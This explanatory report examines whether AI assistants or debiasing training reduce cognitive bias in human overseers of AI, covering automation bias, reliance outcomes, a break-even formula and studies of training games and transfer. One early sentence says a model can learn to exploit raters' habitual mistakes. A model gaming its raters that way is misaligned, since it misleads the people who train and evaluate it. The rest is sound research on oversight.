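# Can AI assistants reliably reduce human cognitive bias in high-stakes oversight decisions?

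## What oversight decisions are and how bias in them is measured

Human oversight of AI means giving a person the authority to approve, correct, override or halt what an AI system does. It depends on human judgment, which psychologists have known since the 1970s to go wrong in predictable ways. One proposed remedy is another AI system, here called an assistant, that gives the overseer advice, arguments, evidence or questions before the overseer decides. An assistant can remove errors but also introduce them. Measuring which effect is larger requires some definitions and one short formula.

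### Two overseers

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight as deliberate human activity meant to reduce the risks of using an AI system. It consists of monitoring the system's operation and output, and intervening when something looks wrong. The paper is partly a response to Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which requires human oversight of high-risk systems. One of its examples is a hospital tool that checks CT scans of the head for bleeding, highlights suspect regions and gives a probability of haemorrhage. A radiologist then looks at the scan and decides whether to keep the tool's reading or override it. A mistake can mean a missed bleed or unnecessary treatment.

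In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) recruited people online to fact-check single sentences from answers that Google's Gemini models had given to users. Each rater searched the web and marked the sentence as accurate, inaccurate or one of a few labels in between. This work is less urgent than treating a patient, but developers use judgments like these to train and evaluate models, so a model can learn to exploit a mistake that raters make habitually.

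The radiologist's assistant is also the system under review. Jain and colleagues instead gave some of their raters a separate fact-checking model and varied how much of its work the raters saw. Other assistants argue for an answer to persuade a judge, who sees two AI arguments for opposing answers in debate and one AI argument for a single answer in consultancy.

### Bias and noise

A cognitive bias is a systematic tendency to depart from accurate or consistent judgment in a predictable direction. In the classic account, Tversky and Kahneman's *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), people simplify hard judgments of probability with rules of thumb, or heuristics, which usually work well but sometimes lead to severe errors. In one experiment, people read short personality sketches and judged how likely each was to describe an engineer rather than a lawyer. Half were told that the sketches came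 from a group of 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and the other half were told that the group had 30 engineers and 70 lawyers. By the rules of probability, the odds should have differed between the halves by a factor of more than five, but the answers were practically the same. Even when a sketch contained no useful information, people ignored the proportions and said 50–50.

That experiment has a clear right answer, but not every judgment does. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has long objected that a norm of rationality does not always exist, and that heuristics can be both fast and rational. *How Do HCI Researchers Study Cognitive Biases?* (Boonprakong, Tag and colleagues, 2025) summarises the dispute. The objection is weaker for the two overseers above, because the scan either shows a bleed or does not, and the sentence is either true or false. It is stronger for a judge sentencing a defendant,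 where the best available standard may be that similar cases are treated alike.

Bias is only one part of error. In Nesterak's *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About 'Noise'*, Kahneman calls bias the average of the errors and noise their variability, and gives the relation between them:

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Noise can be large without anyone noticing. Executives at an insurance company expected their underwriters to differ by about 10 percent when pricing the same case, but the actual figure was about 55 percent. An AI assistant that advises many people will tend to make their answers more alike, which reduces noise but can increase bias. Suppose a group of reviewers has a bias of 3 and noise of 4, giving a squared error of 25 (3² + 4²). An assistant reduces the noise to 1 but pushes everyone in the same direction, raising the bias to 5. The reviewers now agree far more,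 but their squared error has risen to 26 (5² + 1²).

### The biases that matter most here

Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for and believe evidence that supports what one already thinks. *Experts' Failure to Consider the Negative Predictive Power of Symptom Validity Tests* describes an experiment in which researchers steered psychiatrists towards a wrong first diagnosis of depression in a patient who had Alzheimer's disease. The psychiatrists could then ask for more information. Of those who sought more confirming than contradicting evidence, 30% reached the right diagnosis, compared with 73% of those who did the opposite. The psychiatrists chose how to search, so some of that gap may reflect who was already better at diagnosis.

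Anchoring is giving too much weight to the information that comes first. The news report *Bias may affect testing for pulmonary embolism* describes a UCLA study of emergency patients who had heart failure and arrived short of breath. When the recorded reason for the visit mentioned heart failure, doctors were a third less likely to test for a blood clot in the lung. Yet clots turned up equally often in both groups over the next 30 days.

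A diagnosis on a chart may influence doctors through confirmation bias rather than anchoring. Martínez and Martínez (2026), in *Distinguishing anchoring from confirmation bias in diagnostic vignette studies*, point out that a pure anchor works even when it is meaningless, like a random number, whereas a diagnosis is a hypothesis and may prompt a one-sided search for support. To tell the two apart, they recommend varying separately whether the early cue is meaningful and whether doctors write down their own hypotheses before or after seeing it, and including a control group that sees no cue. Unless researchers know what doctors suspected before the cue appeared, they can show that the cue changed the decision but not how.

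Korteling, Gerritsma and Toet (2021), in *Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions*, define three more biases that recur in the debiasing literature. The examples here are made up. The sunk-cost fallacy is continuing with something because one has already put money, time or effort into it. For example, a hospital might keep a poor scan-reading tool because it spent two years installing it. Outcome bias is judging a decision by how it turned out. After a patient dies, a review board might blame the radiologist for an override that was sensible on the evidence. The bias blind spot is seeing oneself as less biased than one's peers. A rater might ignore a warning about relying too heavily on the AI because they are sure it applies only to other raters.

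### Automation bias and the four possible outcomes

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output and discount evidence against it. It can lead an overseer to act on wrong advice (an error of commission), as when a radiologist treats a bleed that the tool flagged by mistake, or to miss a problem because the machine did not flag it (an error of omission).

Measuring automation bias requires knowing what people would have done without the software. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, had 120 senior medical students prescribe for simulated patients, with one dangerous drug hidden in each list of drugs. The students worked with software that correctly warned about that drug, with no warning system, or with faulty software that failed to warn about it and warned against a safe drug instead. They missed the dangerous drug in 49.1%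 of scenarios with no warning system and 77.8% with the faulty software. Only the increase over 49.1% counts as automation bias.

Working software, by contrast, cut the misses to 8.3%. An assistant can be right or wrong, and the overseer can follow or reject its advice, which makes four outcomes. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, counted all four in an experiment with 240 people who judged whether used cars were overpriced. The stakes were low, but the researchers controlled the AI's accuracy by choosing the cars so that its advice was right exactly 75% of the time. The table shows each outcome as a share of all decisions by people who saw only the AI's overall verdict.

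| | Overseer follows | Overseer rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant right | Correct decision: 50.8% | Underreliance: 24.2% |
| Assistant wrong | Overreliance: 14.1% | Correct decision: 10.9% |

Overreliance is following the assistant when it is wrong, and underreliance is ignoring it when it is right. (With more than two possible answers, an overseer who rejects wrong advice may still pick another wrong answer.) The people in this experiment were right about 62% of the time. They would have been right 75% of the time had they accepted every verdict, so rejecting verdicts lowered their accuracy overall. The aim is what *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) calls appropriate reliance, the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect and to act on the difference. People who do this well enough achieve complementarity, which means that the person and the AI together are more accurate than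 either alone.

The table doesn't distinguish people who agreed because of the AI from people who would have reached the same answer without it. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) therefore counts reliance only where a person has given a first answer, the AI disagrees, and the person then switches or keeps that answer. This isolates the AI's influence better, but it discards every case where the two initially agreed, and it requires a first answer, which many real workflows don't include.

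### When assistance pays

A comparison of accuracy with and without the assistant avoids the problem, because it does not depend on why anyone agreed. Let *p* be the share of cases the assistant gets right. On those cases the overseer alone has accuracy *a*, and with the assistant *a* + *g*, so *g* is the gain. On the remaining cases the overseer alone has accuracy *b*, and with the assistant *b* − *h*, so *h* is the loss. Overall accuracy is then

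- without the assistant: *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*
- with the assistant: *p*(*a* + *g*) + (1 − *p*)(*b* − *h*)

Subtracting the first line from the second gives the net effect of assistance:

*pg* − (1 − *p*)*h*

The overseer's own accuracy has dropped out. Assistance breaks even when *p* = *h* / (*g* + *h*).

In an invented example, good advice raises accuracy by 15 points and bad advice lowers it by 30. The assistant must then be right in more than 30/45 of cases, or 67%, to raise accuracy overall. If errors on the cases it gets wrong do ten times as much harm as errors on the others, perhaps because those cases are the rare and dangerous ones, the 30-point loss counts as 300 and the break-even point rises to 300/315, about 95%.

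The same arithmetic applies to any change in the help people get. Mishra and colleagues showed some participants two extra AI verdicts, one based only on the photographs and one only on the car's specifications. These participants followed correct advice more often than the others (74.7% against 69.8%) but overrode wrong advice less often (35.8% against 41.9%), so they were more likely to agree with the AI but no better at spotting its mistakes. With *g* at 4.9 points, *h* at 6.1 points and *p* at 75%, the formula gives a net gain of just over 2 points. The measured gain was 2.2 points, which was not statistically significant.

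*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten datasets from medicine, misinformation detection and other fields, in which the AI was right 77% of the time. Its estimates imply that correct advice raised people's accuracy by about 5.5 points and incorrect advice lowered it by about 5.3, for a net gain of roughly 3 points. These effects are modest and hold only for the mix of cases in those datasets.

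### Why overseers see the assistant's worst cases

Overseers often see a harder mix of cases than the AI does, because organisations have little reason to spend expert time on cases that a machine handles well and so pass on the doubtful ones. Hybridization makes this a rule by sending each case to whichever of the person or the AI is expected to judge it better. Jain and colleagues did this with their fact-checking model, which was right on 87.7% of all 1,918 sentences. The 280 sentences where its confidence was lowest went to people. On those, the model was right 60.5% of the time and unaided people were right 71.3% of the time.

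In the invented example, with its gain of 15 and loss of 30, the assistant adds about 9 points at 87.7% accuracy and takes away nearly 3 at 60.5%. In practice *g* and *h* would probably shift too, since hard cases are also hard for people. But an assistant's overall accuracy is the wrong number to use for an overseer who sees only its doubtful cases.

A radiologist who reads every scan only partly escapes this selection. The tool's advice matters only when the two initially disagree, and the tool is less reliable in those cases than it is overall. In the datasets of Berger and colleagues, the AI disagreed with the person's own judgment in about a third of cases and was right in roughly 62% of those, compared with 77% of all cases.

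### Four tests of "reliably"

Debiasing is any intervention meant to reduce a cognitive bias or its effect on decisions, and an AI assistant can be one. A good result in one experiment is not enough to call its help reliable.

The help should have breadth, meaning that it works across biases. Remedies tend to be specific, so an assistant that reduces one bias may leave the overseer's other biases unchanged. Martínez and Martínez suggest that a structured delay before the final decision may be enough against anchoring, while confirmation bias often needs a more laborious method, such as "consider the opposite", in which people give reasons why their first judgment could be wrong.

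The help should also transfer to tasks unlike the training. Near transfer is improvement on similar test items, and far transfer is improvement in different, real decisions. Korteling and colleagues hold far transfer to a strict standard, requiring researchers to measure people's behaviour in realistic conditions without those people knowing. Retention is how much of the effect remains after a delay. Korteling and colleagues accept two weeks as a minimum but concede that this is not long for practical purposes. With an assistant, retention can mean that the benefit lasts while people keep using it or that some of it remains after they stop.

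Finally, the help must not add errors as harmful as those it removes. Overall accuracy cannot show whether it does, because it counts a missed bleed and a needless follow-up scan as one error each. The extra verdicts in the used-car experiment raised accuracy by about 2 points, but the benefit would disappear if a mistake on the cars the AI got wrong did about 2.4 times as much harm as a mistake on the others.

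## How much debiasing training helps and how long it lasts

Training people to avoid bias is the oldest remedy for biased judgment and the natural alternative to an AI assistant. Once a course exists, teaching one more overseer costs very little, and the overseer needs no extra software to make a decision. Psychologists have tested this kind of training since the 1970s. The early results were poor, and the later ones are better but easy to overstate.

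### Why the early results discouraged researchers

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff (1982), in *Debiasing*, reviewed attempts to reduce two biases. One was overconfidence, which is being surer of one's answers than their accuracy justifies. The other was hindsight bias, the feeling, once one knows how something turned out, that one could have predicted it. Researchers had proposed four strategies, each more demanding than the one before:

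1. warn people that the bias exists
2. tell them which way it pushes their judgments
3. give them feedback on their own judgments
4. train them at length, with feedback and coaching

According to *How Can Decision Making Be Improved?* (Milkman, Chugh and Bazerman, 2009), the first three strategies did very little, and even intensive personal feedback brought only moderate improvement. The paper adds that these findings had held up under 25 years of scrutiny.

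One of Fischhoff's own experiments shows that a warning can fail completely. In *The Perceived Informativeness of Factual Information* (1976), he gave volunteers two-choice general-knowledge questions with the correct answer circled and asked how likely they would have thought that answer if they had not seen it. One question was whether Aladdin was Persian or Chinese. People who had to guess gave the correct answer, Chinese, an average probability of 13%. People who had seen it circled believed they would have given it 32%.

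Fischhoff told one group about hindsight bias, its direction and its likely cause, and advised them to think of reasons why the wrong answer might have seemed right. Across the 27 questions, people who did not know the answers had given the correct ones an average probability of 53%. Among volunteers who knew the answers, those who got no warning said they would have given 62%, and those who got the full explanation said 63%. In a text for analysts, the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence compares such biases to optical illusions, which persist even when people know about them. It adds that people who evaluate analysts' past work are also judging in hindsight.

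Feedback helped more, but its benefits were limited. A person's probabilities are well calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the answers they call 80% likely turn out to be right. In *Training for calibration*, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) gave people 11 sessions of 200 probability judgments, with detailed feedback after each session. People learned a good deal, but almost all of the improvement came from the first round of feedback. It carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others.

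Milkman and colleagues note that performance pay, repetition and high-stakes incentives have little if any effect on a wide range of biases. Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues write in *Debiasing Decisions* (2015) that the early failures of training led scientists and policymakers to concentrate instead on incentives and on how choices are presented.

### How the training games work

A 2005 report to the president gave US intelligence agencies a reason to try debiasing training again. It found that analysts had discounted evidence that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction, because it did not fit what they already believed. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, which funds research for the agencies, later paid for training games and videos to reduce six biases that affect intelligence analysis.

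Morewedge and colleagues tested two of the games. In the first, *Missing: The Pursuit of Terry Hughes*, the player looks for a missing neighbour and clears her of criminal activity. Each of the three levels follows the same steps:

1. The player makes decisions on limited evidence, such as how to test a hunch or what to make of a character's behaviour. These situations tend to draw out confirmation bias and the fundamental attribution error, which is explaining what people do by their character and overlooking their circumstances.
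2. At the end of the level, experts explain each bias with examples. The player then rates how biased their own decisions were, which tests for the bias blind spot.
3. The player sees how biased those decisions actually were.
4. The player practises on new problems and gets immediate feedback.

Players also learn ways to avoid each bias, such as looking for alternative explanations and evidence against their first idea. They learn some formal rules too, for example that two events together can't be more likely than either alone, and that a large sample is a better guide than a small one.

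The second game has a similar structure but covers three other biases: anchoring, overreliance on representativeness, and social projection. Overreliance on representativeness means judging how likely something is by how closely it resembles a typical case, as people did when they ignored the numbers of engineers and lawyers. Social projection is the assumption that other people think and feel as we do. Players who get practice questions wrong receive more of them, up to 16 in all.

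Each game takes about an hour. The researchers compared the games with two half-hour videos on the same biases, in which a narrator defines each bias, actors demonstrate it, and the narrator suggests ways to avoid it. The games use all four of Fischhoff's strategies, while the videos use the first two and give some advice.

### What the two games achieved

In the laboratory, each person took a bias test, was randomly assigned to play a game or watch a video, and then took a second version of the test. A third version followed online, 8 weeks later in the first experiment and 12 weeks later in the second. In the first experiment, 243 people finished the laboratory part, and in the second, 238 did. About a fifth of them did not complete the follow-up.

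The table gives the reductions in bias as Cohen's *d*, the average change divided by a standard deviation (a measure of how spread out the numbers are). Researchers conventionally call 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

| Bias | Game, at once | Game, follow-up | Video, at once | Video, follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **First experiment (8 weeks)** | | | | |
| Bias blind spot | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
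| Fundamental attribution error | 1.12 | 0.72 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| Confirmation bias | 1.09 | 0.58 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| All three combined | 1.68 | 1.11 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| **Second experiment (12 weeks)** | | | | |
| Anchoring | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| Social projection | 1.11 | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.14 |
| Representativeness | 1.51 | 1.05 | 1.80 | 1.09 |
| All three combined | 1.74 | 1.16 | 1.75 | 1.07 |

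The first game reduced bias by 46% immediately and by 35% after 8 weeks. The second reduced it by 32% immediately and by 24% after 12 weeks. About three quarters of the gain remained at follow-up. Confirmation bias, probably the most important of the six for an overseer, returned faster. Only a little over half of the first game's effect on it remained after 8 weeks.

The first game taught players about three kinds of confirmation bias, and the test covered those and three others. Right after training, players improved almost equally on both sets (0.78 and 0.79). Eight weeks later they had kept more of the gain on the untaught kinds (0.65) than on the taught ones (0.24), though the difference was not significant once the researchers allowed for players' starting scores. This is good evidence of near transfer, since players had not simply memorised the practice problems.

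Recognising a bias turned out to be a separate skill from avoiding it. People who had just watched the video scored higher on a test of recognising the first three biases than people who had just played the game (69 versus 59 out of 100), but the players' own bias had fallen much further.

Morewedge and colleagues suggest that the games worked better than the videos because they gave players personal feedback and practice, but say that more research is needed to establish the reason. The games also took twice as long as the videos and taught extra rules, either of which could explain some of the difference. The participants were volunteers from Pittsburgh, mostly in their twenties, rather than working analysts.

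Korteling and colleagues call the anchoring result meaningless because the questions meant to measure anchoring were so inconsistent with one another. They draw no conclusion about anchoring from any of the studies they reviewed. This leaves a serious gap in the evidence for cases such as a radiologist seeing a tool's probability before forming an opinion.

### What other teams found

Korteling and colleagues searched for studies that tested whether debiasing lasts or transfers. They screened 52 articles and kept 12. Of the 40 they dropped, 29 did not properly investigate a way of reducing cognitive bias, six tested only near transfer, and five tested neither retention nor transfer. All 12 remaining studies measured retention after at least 14 days. Eleven used games or videos. Only one of the 12 tested real transfer, by presenting students with a business case.

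Most of the games still reduced bias after 8 to 12 weeks, but some biases did not improve:

- **Bias blind spot.** A game that Clegg and colleagues tested reduced it for at least 8 weeks. When Shaw and colleagues tried to replicate the result, neither the game nor the video reduced it.
- **Confirmation bias.** Games usually reduced it. The training video had no effect on it in Clegg and colleagues' study, and in Shaw and colleagues' study the bias rose slightly after the video, though not significantly.
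- **Social projection.** In a second study by Clegg and colleagues, the video reduced it at first, but after 12 weeks only the game still had an effect.
- **The gambler's fallacy**, the belief that a run of one outcome makes the opposite outcome due. Lee and colleagues combined a game with a slideshow lecture and reduced other errors of representativeness for four weeks, but not this one.
- **Sunk-cost fallacy and outcome bias.** Only Aczel and colleagues covered these. Four weeks after their training, people had improved only on a combined score for four statistical errors, which did not include either bias.

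In three of the four studies with repeated play, two sessions reduced bias more than one. In Clegg and colleagues' second study, this benefit appeared only after 12 weeks. Dunbar and colleagues compared immediate with delayed feedback in another game and found no difference, which suggests that the timing of feedback matters less than one might expect.

These 12 articles overlap heavily in the biases, methods and kinds of decision they cover, so they provide less evidence than 12 more varied articles would. Korteling and colleagues also suspect that some failed studies of other kinds of training were never published. They conclude that there is not enough evidence that training will substantially improve real-life decisions, and they ask for follow-ups of at least a year.

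### The average effect across many trials

A later review, *Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases* (Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues, 2025), covered far more trials, but only with students. It found 54 randomised trials of debiasing training, with 10,941 participants in total. The main analysis pooled 160 effects from 41 studies that compared trained students with a control group. The average effect was *g* = 0.26 (95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.39).

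Hedges' *g* is the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation of individual scores, with a small correction for small samples. If scores follow a bell curve, a *g* of 0.26 means that the average trained student is less biased than about 60% of untrained students. On a problem where half of untrained students make the biased choice, about 40% of trained students would make it, so training prevents one biased choice for every ten students trained. The confidence interval for *g* corresponds to a range of 35% to 44% of trained students making the biased choice.

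The true figure could be lower. Swaryandini and colleagues rated every trial as having an unclear or high risk of bias, which here means flaws in how a trial was run or reported that could distort its result. They also found some risk of publication bias, which arises when successful trials are more likely to be published.

*Was Elon Right About Cognitive Biases?*, written by members of the review team, reports that games worked better than lectures, and that teaching several biases together worked better than teaching them one at a time. Overconfidence responded well to training with good feedback, as Lichtenstein and Fischhoff had found after their first session, but confirmation bias was almost impossible to reduce.

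That last finding is hard to reconcile with the Terry Hughes game, which reduced confirmation bias by a medium to large amount. Similarly, Swaryandini and colleagues list representativeness among the biases that seem difficult to overcome, yet it fell more than any other bias in Morewedge and colleagues' experiments. How much training reduces a bias seems to depend on the lesson and the test as well as on the bias.

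### A follow-up after six months

Researchers in Spain have followed students for longer after a lesson meant to reduce causal illusions. A causal illusion is the belief that one thing causes another when the two are unrelated. For example, a hospital might credit its scan-reading tool with good outcomes that patients would have had anyway.

Martínez, Matute and colleagues (2024), in *A large-scale study and six-month follow-up of an intervention*, tested a lesson on students aged about 14 in 40 schools. The lesson took about 90 minutes, including the test at the end. Instructors first persuaded the class that wearing a metal ring improved physical and mental performance, and 90% of the students believed it worked at least a little. The instructors then revealed that the ring did nothing and explained that a fair test needs a comparison without the ring, with everything else kept the same.

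For the test, each student played a doctor and decided which of 40 patients should get a new drug. Patients recovered 75% of the time with or without it, so the correct rating of its effectiveness was zero. Students who had taken the lesson gave the drug lower ratings than students who had attended an astronomy workshop instead (*d* = 0.48). They also gave the drug to fewer patients (52.8%, compared with 65.5% in the other group), so they had better evidence of what happened without it.

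To check whether the lesson had simply made students doubt everything, the researchers included a second drug that really worked. The two groups' ratings of that drug did not differ significantly, so the lesson seems to have reduced false beliefs without making students miss a real effect.

Six months later, 257 trained students and 96 students from the same schools who had never had the lesson took a new test. The problem had the same structure but a different story, about an injection that might make evil aliens harmless. Trained students still showed a weaker illusion (*d* = 0.27), which Martínez and colleagues calculate as 51% of the original effect. The improvement in how they gathered evidence had shrunk more. Trained students gave the injection in 60.2% of cases, compared with 65.5% for untrained students.

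Practice may explain some of the remaining effect, since the trained students had taken a similar test six months earlier and the comparison group had not. Even so, an effect still visible six months after a single school lesson is encouraging.

### Why a small average and large single effects can both be true

Much of the gap between an average effect of 0.26 and a game's effect of 1.68 comes from how researchers calculate the two numbers. In an invented example, trained people's bias scores fall from 60 to 40, while an untrained group that takes the same tests goes from 60 to 50 through practice alone. Individual scores have a standard deviation of 20. Changes from one test to the next have a smaller standard deviation, 12, because people who start with high scores tend to stay relatively high.

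- Before and after, trained group only: (60 − 40) / 12 = 1.67
- Trained against untrained, final scores: (50 − 40) / 20 = 0.5

The same course looks more than three times as effective by the first method.

Morewedge and colleagues' figures measure how much people changed from before training to after it, with no untrained group for comparison. The test statistics they report for confirmation bias imply that they divided the average change by the standard deviation of the changes. Practice with the tests can also reduce measured bias. In a study by Rhodes and colleagues, included in Korteling and colleagues' review, people who watched a video unrelated to bias were also less biased 8 weeks later, though the training games had a larger effect.

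Morewedge and colleagues randomly assigned participants to either the game or the video. A rough conversion of their published statistics gives the game an advantage over the video at follow-up of about 0.5 in the first experiment and 0.3 in the second, though the second narrowly missed statistical significance. These figures are much closer to 0.26, but they exclude any effect of the video itself.

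The rest of the gap comes from averaging. Swaryandini and colleagues pooled results from lectures and games, and from biases that are easy and hard to reduce, so their average effect of 0.26 could include courses with no effect and others with effects of 0.5 or more. The causal-illusion lesson had an effect of 0.48 when tested the same day, one of the stronger results against a control group.

An organisation estimating what training would do for its overseers should use results that compare trained people with untrained people, because people can improve on a bias test just by taking it twice. By that measure, a typical course has a small effect. A good course may have a medium effect at first and about half that after six months, on problems that resemble the ones in the course.

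## Whether training carries over to real decisions

A bias course prompts people to watch for bias on a test that follows it, but a radiologist reading the fortieth scan of the day has no such prompt. Training helps the radiologist only if it achieves far transfer, which means it carries over to a decision that looks nothing like the exercises and comes without a reminder.

### Why far transfer is difficult

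Psychologists often divide transfer into three steps: recognising that something learned earlier is relevant, recalling it, and applying it to the new problem. Suppose the radiologist has learned from logic puzzles to look for evidence against a first idea. At work, they must notice that the tool's "no bleed" result is also a first idea, remember the lesson, and work out what evidence against that result would look like on a scan.

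Kahneman thought training fails because people don't recognize when to use it. *Training to reduce cognitive bias may improve decision making after all* (Sellier, Morewedge and Scopelliti, 2024) quotes a 2018 interview in which he allowed that very long training might teach people to reason carefully in response to a cue, but added, "Unfortunately, the world doesn't provide cues."

Surface details make it harder to recognise when a lesson applies. Aczel, Bago and colleagues (2015), in *Is it time for studying real-life debiasing?*, describe an experiment in which people learned that large samples are more reliable than small ones, using examples from one of two subject areas. They applied the rule equally well in both areas straight after the lesson, but two weeks later they did better in the area the examples had come from. Aczel and colleagues designed a three-hour training to get round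 this problem. Students compared cases that looked different to find what they had in common, recalled times when they had made the same mistake, and predicted when they would next need the lesson. Even so, as mentioned earlier, the training reduced only statistical errors.

Even when people recognize that their training is relevant, they may struggle to apply it. In the larger of two experiments in *Identifying obstacles to transfer of critical thinking skills* (2021), 188 Dutch students learned to judge whether a conclusion follows logically, even when it is hard to believe. Their scores rose from 42% to 65% of the maximum on problems like those in the lesson, and from 17% to 35% on a different kind of logic puzzle based on similar principles. Some students got no help with these puzzles. Others got a hint that the lesson was relevant, and some of those also had to write down what they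 remembered or got a summary of the rules. None of this help made a significant difference, which suggests that students knew the rules were relevant but couldn't apply them.

That result is limited because the test came minutes after the lesson, when few students would have needed a hint, and because the experiment had only about an even chance of detecting a small benefit. Failing to recognise when the lesson applies could still be a serious problem weeks later in a different setting. But the experiment suggests that a reminder to "watch out for confirmation bias" is not enough for someone who has never practised acting on it in their own work.

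### A semester of practice

Much longer training can include that practice. Bishop, Feltz and Conway (2026), in *Critical Thinking Classes Can Reduce Common Biases*, studied a university class that taught five rules, such as ignoring sunk costs and not inferring causation from correlation alone. The teacher introduced each rule with an easy case, so that students publicly agreed to it. For the rest of the semester, students worked on harder cases from unrelated subjects, mixed together so that students had to work out which rule applied.

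The researchers asked students to rate how strongly some facts supported a conclusion, from 1 (no reason to accept it) to 7 (a very strong reason). The average rating for a flawed sunk-cost argument fell from 5.4 to 1.4 in the critical thinking class but stayed at about 5.5 in other philosophy classes. Sixteen months later, on new questions, trained students rated the sunk-cost argument 1.9 and the others rated it 4.2. At that point, the two groups' published averages differed by 0.6 to 1.5 standard deviations on the four rules where training helped. Training did not help with the gambler's fallacy, which few students had committed to begin with.

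These are large effects, but they come from only 94 of the original 397 students, and just 28 of those had taken the class. Students had also chosen their own courses. The new questions had the same format as the old ones and came from the same researchers, one of whom had taught the class, so students had an obvious cue to use what they had learned. The study is good evidence that the effects of a semester of practice last, but much weaker evidence of far transfer. The review *Easier Said Than Taught* (2026) describes a similar pattern in the wider literature on teaching critical thinking, where near transfer is achievable but far transfer is still hard to achieve.

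### An unannounced test

Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019) removed the cue in *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, the only test of real transfer that Korteling and colleagues found. The business school HEC Paris offered graduate students a free training session that it said could improve their managerial decisions. Students signed up for a session within a 20-day period and played the Terry Hughes game for 80 to 100 minutes.

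The same students worked alone on a business case in one of their ordinary courses. The syllabus did not mention it, different staff ran it, and nobody connected it with the game. Some students did the case after their training session and others did it before. The researchers dropped 26 people who might have already seen the case, which left 182 trained and 108 untrained students.

The case was modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. Each student led a motor-racing team and had to choose between racing, at the risk of an expensive engine failure, and withdrawing at a large, certain cost. The story and the payoffs favoured racing. One graph showed the temperatures at which engines had failed, but by itself revealed no clear pattern. A second graph showed the temperatures of races without a failure. Comparing the two showed that an engine was almost certain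 to fail in that day's cold, so withdrawing was the better choice.

The racing case required people to seek out evidence that could prove them wrong, which the game had taught with very different problems. For example, players learned to test whether honey made a cake turn out well by baking one without honey, and to check whether someone is an extravert by asking questions that would reveal an introvert.

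Of the untrained students, 72.2% chose to race. Of the trained students, 58.8% did.

### Thirteen points, or 19%

The difference is 13.4 percentage points, or about 19% of the untrained rate of 72.2%. Training prevented roughly one bad decision for every seven or eight students, but about 59% of trained students still made the wrong choice. With groups of this size, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 2 to 25 points.

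*Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, as first printed, said that trained students were 29% less likely to choose the worse option, racing, and Sellier and colleagues repeated that figure in 2024. The correct figure is 19%, which the journal's abstract now gives. A 29% reduction would mean that only about 51% of trained students chose to race, which does not match the published percentages.

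### Other explanations for the gap

Which students had trained before the case depended on scheduling rather than random assignment, so keener or more careful students might have signed up for earlier sessions. Trained students did score slightly higher on a three-question test of resisting intuitive wrong answers (2.44 against 2.18), but they took the test after training, and the training itself could have raised their scores.

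Sellier and colleagues checked in two ways whether differences between early and late sign-ups explained the effect of training. First, they adjusted for gender, work experience, English proficiency, grades and scores on the three-question test, and the effect remained. It also remained when they added business-school admission scores for students who had them. Second, they looked only at students whose session fell within a few days before or after the case. Those students should be more alike, so a gap caused by sign-up timing should shrink.

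| Students included | Untrained who raced | Trained who raced | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 290 | 72.2% | 58.8% | 13.4 points |
| Session within 3 days of the case (94) | 72.7% | 48.0% | 24.7 points |
| Within 2 days (75) | 76.0% | 48.0% | 28.0 points |
| Within 1 day (50) | 85.7% | 50.0% | 35.7 points |

The gap grew instead, which is good evidence against the worry about early sign-ups. But the samples were small. Judging by the percentages and test statistics, the one-day comparison included only 14 untrained students.

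The benefit may also have faded quickly. The table's published figures imply that 24 of the 50 students who had played within the previous three days chose to race (48%), compared with 83 of the 132 who had played earlier (63%). That difference could be due to chance, as could the 9-point gap between the students who had played earlier and the untrained group.

The delay between the game and the case averaged 18 days, but it was at most 11 days for 125 students and 43 to 52 days for the other 57. Of those 57, 63.2% chose to race, compared with 56.8% of the students with the shorter delay. Sellier and colleagues found no significant difference between the two groups, but 57 people are too few to show that the effect lasted. The students with the longer delay also did the case more than three weeks after the last training session, when almost all of their classmates had trained too. The untrained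 students they were compared with therefore came mostly from other classes, and the published analyses don't adjust for class or degree programme.

A harder problem is that the cautious choice was also the correct one, so training could have improved students' reasoning or only made them more reluctant to take a risk. Two raters who did not know which students had been trained counted the arguments in each student's written explanation. Trained students gave fewer arguments for racing than untrained students (an average of 1.45 versus 2.07) but not significantly more against it (1.23 versus 1.08). They paid no more attention to temperature, the key to the case, and were less confident in their answers.

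Sellier and colleagues considered this possibility and found that training still had an effect after they adjusted for confidence, though only just (*p* = 0.047). But how unsure people are of an answer is different from how much they prefer the safe option. A second case in which racing was the right choice would have helped show whether training improved judgment or only made people more cautious. The Spanish researchers made a similar comparison possible by including a drug that really worked. Bishop and colleagues asked students to rate two sound arguments as well as the flawed ones, and by the end of the semester their trained students had not become significantly more doubtful of the sound ones. In oversight, someone who halts more decisions after training is not necessarily better at picking the ones to halt.

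This was a field experiment only in a limited sense, because students made the decision on paper, in class, with no engine or money at risk. The researchers wrote in 2024 that it was a single field experiment and that others needed to replicate it in different domains. It remains the best direct evidence that a short course can change an unprompted decision, but it is much stronger evidence for a modest effect over a few days than for a lasting one.

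### Evidence from professionals

Training may carry over differently for working professionals than for students. Professionals know their field well, which could help, but they also have habits to overcome and little time, which could hurt. There is little research on how well training carries over for them.

Trials of bias education and specific debiasing techniques in medical diagnosis have had mixed results. They have mostly used written cases rather than real patients and have not followed doctors for long. AHRQ PSNet, a patient-safety site run by a US government health agency, summarises a broader review of health decisions in which most debiasing methods were "partially successful".

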